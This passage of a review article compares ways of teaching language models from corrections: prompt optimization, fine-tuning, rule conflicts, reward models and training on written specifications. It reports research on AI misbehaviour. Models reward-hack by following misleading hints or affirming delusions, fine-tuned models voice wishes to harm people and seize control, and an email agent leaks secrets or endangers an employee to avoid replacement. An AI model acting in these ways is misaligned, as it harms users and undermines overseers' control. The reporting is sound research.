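| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average. GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where a few sentences can describe a better strategy. For HotpotQA, it wrote that a second search should look for what the first document leaves out rather than rephrase the question. Advice helps less with competition mathematics, where GRPO did better.

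The prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A change to Qwen's weights couldn't be transferred to GPT-4.1 Mini like this.

But the GRPO training may have been too short. Scores barely improved on HotpotQA and got slightly worse on IFBench, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) continued reinforcement learning until performance stopped improving, which took roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. In two of their three test environments, no prompt fully matched the result. Together, the two studies suggest that optimizing prompts produces faster gains, but that training weights can eventually produce larger ones.

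GEPA can also fail when it has too few attempts. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that with 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did.

A prompt can overfit too. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA to improve an agent that works in the command line. The agent's success rate on the tasks it had practised rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the researchers added new tasks, it scored 54.5% on the whole set, while the original agent scored 56.8%. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it consisted of lessons about particular practice tasks. ICAI's principle about the hot sauce Sahawiq was the same kind of mistake.

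But the drop is small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 12 old tasks and 10 new ones, each run twice, so the gap on the whole set would be one run out of 44. The researchers work for a company that makes a competing method, which did best in the study. When they trained with GEPA on the full set, the score reached 72.7%.

Written rules have a clearer advantage when the system learns the wrong feature, because somebody may be able to find the faulty rule and delete it. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately rewarded bad behaviour. In one environment, half the questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model scored points for following it. In another, the model scored points for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. The prompts that GEPA wrote usually described these tricks openly. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned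 them less often in their written reasoning.

The researchers then had an LLM delete the offending instructions from the prompts. Bad behaviour fell and the quality they wanted rose. However, they had told the LLM which trick to look for, and most of their experiments had explicitly asked GEPA to find tricks. A few prompts also produced the bad behaviour without describing it.

### Feedback that spreads too far

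A user who says "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" has said when the feedback applies, but a model may still apply it to other emails. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations. One was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. The tests included requests where the feedback applied, unrelated requests, and similar requests where it didn't apply, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

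They compared several ways of giving the feedback to Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The middle column shows how much better the answers followed the feedback where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column shows how much the answers changed where the feedback didn't apply, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
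| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| DPO on original and revised answers | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Ordinary preference training did badly on both counts. Its data contained only cases where the feedback applied, so the model saw no examples of where not to apply it. But when the feedback was in the prompt instead, the model applied it to irrelevant cases about as often, even with an instruction to use it only where relevant. Asking the model to think first about whether the feedback applied reduced this problem, but the model then often failed to follow the feedback where it should have.

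Stephan and colleagues propose a method called C3PO, which uses GPT-4 to write requests where the feedback applies and near misses where it doesn't. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset. Where the feedback applies, DPO trains the model to prefer its revised answer to its original one. For the near misses and unrelated requests, the model trains on its own original answers, which keeps its behaviour on them roughly the same. The leaflet company could similarly include training examples of contracts and condolence letters that the assistant should not shorten.

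Newer systems that store preferences as text still apply them where they don't belong. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests models that remember a user's preferences, such as a taste for jokes and emojis, on tasks such as writing to a court clerk to ask for more time. The models misapplied preferences at rates of up to 86.48%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20% of answers to eight questions Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but in only 6% of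 answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

The model seems to have learned something about intent as well as code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and someone who secretly gives users unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

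That study found that harmful data from four unrelated fields acted through the same small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked these patterns during training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the patterns to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in overlapping ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. We would expect this overlap if the effects of training spread through shared features.

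Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is by training 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. But only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs.

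The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But to know when to stop, a developer has to test for misalignment during training.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, and its cause as disputed. The choice of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but showed it at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

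Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect, though it seems weaker. The same review cites rates of 2% to 17% from harmful medical or security examples, and no effect from insecure code. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that broad misalignment rises in susceptible models when the prompt presents harmful answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. A store of raw past cases usually presents them as behaviour to continue, but the cases affect the model only while they are in its prompt.

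None of these experiments used ordinary edits, and shortening leaflets is unlikely to make a model malicious. But if hurried editors kept approving leaflets with incomplete safety warnings, training on their choices might teach the assistant to be careless in other documents too.

### When each route has the advantage

With only a few corrections, putting them in text usually works better than training on them. One clear comment is enough to write a rule, and 16 examples in a prompt did as well as training on them. But the gains from prompts level off sooner. In tests by Skianis and Likas, going from 8 to 16 examples added 4.1 points, and going from 16 to 32 added only 0.4. With hundreds or thousands of corrections, training can keep improving the model, mainly on cases similar to the corrected ones.

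It also matters whether anyone can put the lesson into words. GEPA did best where a short description of a strategy solved most of the problem. In the short-story experiment by Ye and Benton, training the grader on critiques worked much better than giving it a written rubric. Lessons about brevity probably fall somewhere in between. An editor can easily write "keep liability clauses", but may find it hard to explain why one sentence of a condolence letter is too much.

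More capable models make better use of lessons given as text. Larger models benefited more from MAC's rules, and in the artificial-language tests, results varied far more between models with prompting than with fine-tuning. Larger models are not safer to train, however, since training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment consistently only in the largest ones.

A company with many corrections can use both fine-tuning and written rules, since adding rules improved even the fine-tuned model in the RIMRULE tests. The leaflet company could train on its thousands of leaflet edits and put written rules for contracts and condolence letters in the prompt, at least until editors have corrected enough of those documents to train on.

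## What happens when rules or corrections conflict

The leaflet editors want short text and complete safety warnings. In most leaflets the assistant can provide both. But suppose a draft contains a 60-word warning against mixing the cleaner with bleach, and 20 words would cover the main danger. The assistant then has to either shorten the warning or leave the text longer than the editors want.

This is a collision, a conflict between two rules that arises only in particular cases. A contradiction is a conflict between rules that no output can satisfy together, such as "always spell it *colour*" and "always spell it *color*". People can also disagree, as the editors do about "in which". Each editor may be consistent, and the conflict appears only when the company combines their corrections.

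A careful reader can find contradictions in the rule file. Collisions are harder to find because someone has to think of a case that triggers them. Disagreements don't show up in the file unless someone recorded who wanted what.

### Conflicts that the model settles silently

A model may resolve a conflict without mentioning it, even when the conflict is visible in the file. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models prompts that assigned two opposing roles with equal authority, such as affirming users and challenging them. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models pointed out a conflict in 96% of answers. When the models did ordinary tasks under the same prompts, half of their answers mentioned no tension, and only 7% stated that the roles were incompatible.

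In 45% of the task answers, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% were compromises, but 35% of these still leaned to one side. Models more often gave each role its own part of the answer when the prompt described the two roles separately, and more often took a side when it blended their traits into one description.

When two rules conflict, their order can affect which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on contradictory instructions, such as different capitalization styles for the same field name. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies mentioned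 the conflict or hedged. If a company doesn't state which of its rules takes precedence, their order may therefore determine which one the model follows.

### Five ways to decide which rule wins

Courts have three traditional maxims for conflicting laws. *ContextLens* (2026), a study of AI for legal compliance, lists them as follows: a higher law overrides a lower one, a specific law overrides a general one, and a later law overrides an earlier one. A company can also write exceptions into its rules or consider the purpose of each rule. The leaflet file's rule on warnings already includes an exception, "even if the leaflet gets longer". To compare the methods, suppose the file contained only "Shorten the text" and "Keep safety warnings in full".

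If the company sets a fixed priority of warnings over brevity, all 60 words stay. The ranking also applies where it makes little sense. For example, if a draft prints the same warning on both sides of the leaflet, the assistant may keep both copies.

Models don't reliably follow a ranking either. Laddha and colleagues labelled instructions with priority numbers and told the models that the lower number wins. None of the 14 models reached 95% compliance, even with only two priority levels. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a sentence giving an agent's skill documents (its instructions for particular tasks) absolute precedence over its memory. With that sentence, one model followed the documents at least 97% of the time on three kinds of conflict, but a small Llama model followed them less often on factual conflicts, down from 52% to 41%. The sentence also turned a refusal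 that had protected the user into compliance in most runs, even though it didn't mention safety.

A model can also follow a ranking of rules and still do something the rules' author never intended. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying them. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there could do more harm, a comparison between harms that the ranking didn't settle.

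If the more specific rule takes priority, the bleach warning also stays, because the rule on warnings covers one kind of text and the rule on brevity covers everything. But lawyers disagree about whether a specific rule replaces the general one or adds to it. *ContextLens* treats the special provisions of EU data protection law on children and sensitive data as overriding the general conditions, while some scholars want both sets of conditions met. If the warnings rule replaces the brevity rule, the warning can be any length. If both apply, the assistant has to keep every hazard and instruction but can cut the filler, which is probably what the editors want.

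If the later rule takes priority, the result depends on which complaint came last. The model keeps the full warning if the company added the warnings rule after the brevity rule, and shortens it if the brevity rule came later. This method suits someone who has changed their mind, and TellOnce uses it when a user says "from now on", but it doesn't suit two wishes that the editors hold at the same time. The model may also follow the older rule instead, because teams usually add new rules at the bottom of a file, and the models in Laddha's tests mostly followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message.

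The maxims can also conflict. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which encodes Italian court rulings as logical rules, includes a 2022 decision by a court in Bari that neck pain is merely pain, not a medical condition. An earlier ruling by a higher court reached the opposite conclusion. The later ruling should prevail under one maxim and the higher court's under another, so the software reports a contradiction instead of choosing between them.

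An exception written into a rule can settle a conflict, as in "Shorten the text, except safety warnings." Many of the rules that MAC learned for privacy tagging, such as the one about dates in court documents, have this form. But someone has to foresee the conflicts, and there can be many. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) used a test constitution with ten principles, twelve priority rules and four conditional or overriding rules, so most of the document was about conflicts. Ten principles form 45 pairs, so if each priority rule covers one pair, 33 pairs have no priority rule of their own.

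The last method is to ask what each rule is for. The editors want brevity so that customers read the leaflet, and full warnings so that nobody gets hurt. A 35-word version that keeps every hazard and instruction might serve both purposes better than either the 60-word or the 20-word version. This method often gives the best answer, but it depends more on the model's judgement than the other methods do, and two models may judge differently.

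### Ripple-down rules

Exceptions are easier to write once a case has shown that they are needed. By around 1990, researchers had worked out a way to do this for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), the method grew out of frustration with maintaining Garvan ES1, a system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. *Ripple Down Rules*, an annotated list of publications, summarizes a 1990 paper in which Compton and Jansen argued that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion. Experts instead justify the conclusion in a particular context, so a system should collect their knowledge one case at a time.

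A correction works like this:

1. The system reaches a conclusion about a case, and the expert rejects it and gives the right one.
2. The expert compares the new case with the cornerstone case, which is the stored case that led to the faulty rule, and picks a feature that distinguishes them.
3. The system adds a new rule based on that feature as an exception to the faulty rule, and stores the new case as the new rule's cornerstone.

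Richards gives the example of a system with the rule that an animal that croaks is a frog. The system is then given a toad, which also croaks. The expert might pick the toad's short back legs as the difference, and the system adds the exception that a croaking animal with short back legs is a toad. The frog rule stays as it was, because in the pure form of the method nobody ever changes or deletes a rule.

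In the leaflet company, the first rule might be "shorten", with a paragraph of company history stored as its cornerstone case. When the assistant shortens the bleach warning, an editor restores it and adds the exception "unless the passage is a safety warning". If a later draft prints the same warning twice, another editor can add an exception to the exception. The position of each rule determines which one applies, so the assistant never has to weigh brevity against safety. The stored cases show why each exception exists.

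Pathologists have used ripple-down rules for decades. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, which ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, roughly 200 of them before the system went into use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS wrote comments for about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that couldn't connect to it.

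A company called Pacific Knowledge Systems then turned the method into a product. Its customers use over 800 sets of rules, the largest with about 16,000, and the median time to add a rule is a minute or two. For one set of 3,000 rules, experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which analysed the company's usage logs, found that experts could add rules quickly however large or old the set was. These figures measure how easily rules can be maintained rather than their medical accuracy. Most of them come from the company, in which Compton owns a small share.

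Ripple-down rules have also done well on unfamiliar cases. IBM researchers compared them with statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from across India.

The method has its own drawbacks. In versions that allow several conclusions per case, an expert may have to correct the same mistake in more than one place, although commercial versions automate this. A bad rule also stays in the system, with exceptions added to it. Laboratory results are mostly numbers, whereas a model has to judge whether a passage in a leaflet is a safety warning. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) adapts a similar idea to language models. When a rule proves too broad, one model describes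 the exceptions and another rewrites the rule to include them.

Ripple-down rules don't resolve disagreements between experts. If one editor adds an exception that allows final prepositions and the next adds an exception to that, the last editor's exception takes precedence.

### A stress test of published specifications

AI companies face similar conflicts on a larger scale. They publish model specifications, long documents that set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases where the principles in these documents conflict.

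The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. Different versions of each request leaned toward one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers selected a varied set of 300,000.

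Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

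The team also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, because disagreement between companies' models could reflect their different specifications. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply clearly in 0.7% of scenarios where they mostly agreed and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one example, helping the user broke a safety principle, while refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

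Some problems came from ambiguous rules rather than contradictory ones. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. For example, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained no false statements. One judge found it compliant, but another thought leaving out established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy.

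The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these percentages don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The test compares models' answers, so it can also miss conflicts that all the models settle in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues judged that refusing followed the specification's principle of factual accuracy but broke its principle of presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion.

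### The comparison with law

These problems resemble those of judges, who also have to apply general language to cases its authors didn't foresee. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI alignment and jurisprudence share a structure. A judge looks at the rules and then at past decisions. If several readings fit equally well, the judge chooses among them based on values such as justice or good policy, and gives reasons that guide later judges. Similarly, a language model continues patterns from its training data, and developers add principles to steer it when several answers would fit.

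Caputo draws on two legal theories. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret the law through the principles behind it, which Caputo compares to training with a constitution. Cass Sunstein described legal reasoning as analogy from case to case, which is closer to keeping a store of past corrections. Caputo thinks alignment needs a better combination of rules and cases. Ripple-down rules are a simple example of such a combination, since each rule comes with the case that prompted it.

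He and colleagues point out that methods for training models on written principles have nothing comparable to the courts' appeals, binding precedents and records of why lawmakers adopted a rule. Courts also have ways of dealing with badly written rules. Under the irreconcilability canon, for example, if lawmakers adopt two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, neither takes effect. Dropping both rules would be reasonable for the two spellings of "colour", but not for the bleach warning, because brevity and full warnings usually work well together.

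He et al. tested two ideas borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules and told the models which method of interpretation to use. Both changes made a panel of AI judges more consistent, but the judges could still agree on a bad interpretation.

### How training settles a disagreement

Preference training resolves every conflict between corrections. For the bleach warning, the reward model combines the editors' cuts and their restored warnings into one score for each version, and training favors the version with the higher score. The scores don't show that the corrections conflicted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about training from written principles, where annotators and training algorithms must choose between conflicting principles and have considerable discretion in doing so.

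In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what happens when different people's preferences conflict. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each alternative.

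The reason is that training balances the reward model's predictions against people's actual choices. When it has finished, every output $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side adds up the wins that the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side is $a$'s Borda score. An output with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has a higher Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

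Suppose the editors disagree about the bleach warning, and the company shows them three versions. Version A is the shortened warning, B is the full warning, and C is the full warning printed twice. Sixty percent of the editors care most about brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% never want a warning shortened and rank them B, C, A.

| Version | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
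|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shortened) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (full) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (full, printed twice) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A would win a majority vote against either B or C, but training favours B because it has the highest Borda score. If we set C's reward to 0, the rewards that balance the equation are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of editors would choose B over A, when only 40% do. If the assistant starts out writing all three versions equally often, training with an optimization pressure of $\beta = 10$ would make it write B about 95% of the time.

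### Is the compromise a fault?

There is a good case for version B, because every editor ranks it first or second, while 40% of them rank A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the differences between people are random noise that affects every output alike.

But the result depends on which versions the company included. Although C is nobody's favourite, leaving it out would make A win by 0.6 to 0.4. The editors could also manipulate the result. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the scores would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and training would favour A.

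Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, while low-income students may miss money they need for college. With only two options, Borda count and majority vote always agree, so a simple vote would make the same mistake. Collecting more of people's choices wouldn't help either, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. But they warn that giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

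For the bleach warning, B is probably the right answer, and a committee of editors might well have chosen it. The problem is that the company never learns there was a decision to make. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the output or judge it by different standards.

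They tested these models on a dataset in which half the choices were about which answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful, without telling the models which were which. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined choices revealed the conflict.

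The conflict affected how reward models scored responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. When the researchers used the low end of the score range from one of their new models, the rate fell to 13.4%. The new model was 66.2% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

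The leaflet company could use such a model to find drafts its editors are likely to disagree about. The range of scores doesn't show who disagrees or why, so the company would still have to ask the editors.

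## Training written rules into the weights

The leaflet company could settle the conflict over the bleach warning with a new rule: "Keep every hazard and instruction in a safety warning, and cut whatever else the customer does not need." The company could include this rule in every prompt it gives the assistant. But agents often break rules in their prompts, and a long rule file takes up space each time. The company could instead train the model until it follows the rule without having it in the prompt.

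Training adjusts a model's weights using examples or documents, so a person or, more often, a language model first has to produce these from the written rule.

### Constitutional AI, context distillation and deliberative alignment

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers using about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model answered requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticized its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating the process several times. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions.

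In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The reward model's training data used these choices in place of human judgments about harm, but kept human judgments about helpfulness. The rest of the process worked like ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human labels for harm. Part of this gain came from a change of goal. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, while the new judges were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. But written principles also let Anthropic pursue the new goal without collecting new labels for harm.

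Bai and colleagues also argue that written principles make training more transparent. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can summarize their combined effect, but anyone can read ten principles. However, a model interprets the principles each time it compares two answers, so the executor problem moves into the training data.

Context distillation is a simpler method. It trains a model to behave without a text as it behaved when the text was in its prompt, which is also how Cursor trained its coding agent with hints. In the version that Snell, Klein and Zhong described in 2022, training minimizes

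$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid q, c)\ \|\ p_w(y \mid q)\big)$$

Here $p(y \mid q, c)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $q$ with the rules $c$ in its prompt, and $p_w(y \mid q)$ is the trained model's probability without them. Suppose the assistant writes a complete bleach warning 95% of the time with the rules and 40% of the time without. If we consider only whether the warning is complete, the divergence is 0.70. Training brings it toward zero by raising the 40% toward 95%. The model also learns to write an incomplete warning 5% of the time, unless someone removes the incomplete answers before training.

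OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for models that write out their reasoning. OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about it. When a request looks risky, the model recalls the relevant policy, works out how it applies, and answers. The rule is stored in the weights, but a person or another model can read it in the reasoning.

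People wrote the rules in these early examples, but a company can also train a model on rules inferred from cases. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) derives a safety guideline by contrasting cases and then trains the model to follow it.

### SIEVE: learning rules from three examples

Context distillation normally needs many realistic questions to practise on, which a company with a new rule file may not have. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, generate the questions from the rules themselves. In their main test, a model had to calculate the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, such as 15% off for senior citizens who spend at least $50. The researchers supplied only the rules and three example questions. SIEVE then works as follows:

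1. A model splits the text into separate rules.
2. A second model picks some rules that could apply together, and the first writes a new question that involves them.
3. The first model goes through the full list and marks the rules that the question really requires.
4. It answers the question with only those rules in its prompt.
5. Training adjusts its weights so that it gives similar answers with no rules in its prompt.

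After training on about 8,000 generated questions, a small Qwen model priced 36% of the test carts correctly without seeing any rules. When the researchers used the same questions but put all 30 rules in the prompt at step 4, the trained model priced only 30% correctly. Training on just the three example questions gave 3%.

The trained model also did over a third better than the original model did with all 30 rules in its prompt. So training can improve how well a model applies rules, as well as save space in the prompt. This is probably because the model makes fewer mistakes when its prompt contains only the relevant rules, which gives it better answers to train on.

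Even so, the model would quote the wrong price for nearly two carts in three. Someone who read the 30 rules could work out what each customer should pay but couldn't predict what the model would charge. The method also needs a model that can already use the rules. A small Llama model got 4.5% of carts right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

The leaflet company could use SIEVE to generate thousands of practice drafts from its short rule file. However, Asawa and colleagues tested SIEVE only on tasks with checkable answers, which excludes judgments such as how long a condolence letter should be.

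### Model spec midtraining

All of these methods train a model on examples of good behaviour. As with the student who chose Brown over Penn State, several reasons can explain the same examples, so the model may learn the wrong one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by teaching the model about its rules before it sees any examples. After the first, general stage of training, they train it on many documents, written by an AI model, that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune it on examples.

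The researchers demonstrated the idea with chats in which the model expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. For each specification, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

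The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these tendencies less strongly.

The leaflet company could use this to control what the assistant learns from its editors' cuts. Documents explaining that customers skip long leaflets, and so miss the warnings, should give the assistant a different idea of brevity than documents about saving paper would.

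Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with less clear results. Documents that praise America could make a model more pro-American even without the cheese training, so they measured whether the two kinds of training together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Across 12 comparisons (six models and two values), the combination had a clear extra effect in six, a marginal one in another, and no detectable one in the other five. Their Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability. They had to reconstruct some of the materials and trained each version only once, so part of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

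The more practical experiment gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues tested agentic misalignment, which here means harmful actions by an AI agent trying to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that looked nothing like the test.

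| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the specification | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The baseline in the middle row copies the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment but not the reinforcement learning, so the full method might have done better. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 themselves, they got 44% with examples alone and 6% with documents first, close to the original figures.

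The documents helped most when examples were scarce. On Qwen2.5, training on documents plus examples worked about as well as training on 40 times as much example data without the documents. On Qwen3, examples with written reasoning caught up once there were enough of them, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

### Conflicting examples and rules without examples

A company's corrections rarely all agree with its written rules. To see what happens when the two conflict, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages. A written Charter gives each voyage to a qualified crew according to fixed criteria, starting with who has had the fewest runs that year. The competing motive is profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew.

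Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of material about the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen even though the Charter pointed to another. After this change, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

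This is less surprising given that those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which motive should take priority. The leaflet company's data could easily follow the same pattern. Most of the cuts remove padding, which is consistent with any interpretation of brevity, so a few hurried edits that shorten warnings might teach the assistant more about how to treat warnings than all the documents did.

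The documents gave more protection in the email agent test. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% of the examples did, misalignment reached 67% even with the documents, about the same as in a model with no training on the specification.

Documents could also help with rules for which the company has no examples, such as a rule about contracts when editors have corrected only leaflets. In the crew experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses, and models followed those five whether or not they had read about the Charter. On the other two clauses, reading about the Charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two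 clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

Training a model on examples of some rules can even make it follow other rules less often. Baines and colleagues also wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned models on code that used four of the rules but not four others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four rules in the code rose from about 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from about 75% to 50%. A company that trains on examples should therefore include examples of every rule it cares about.

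### Rules with and without reasons

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue for explaining rules rather than only stating them. The document sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training.

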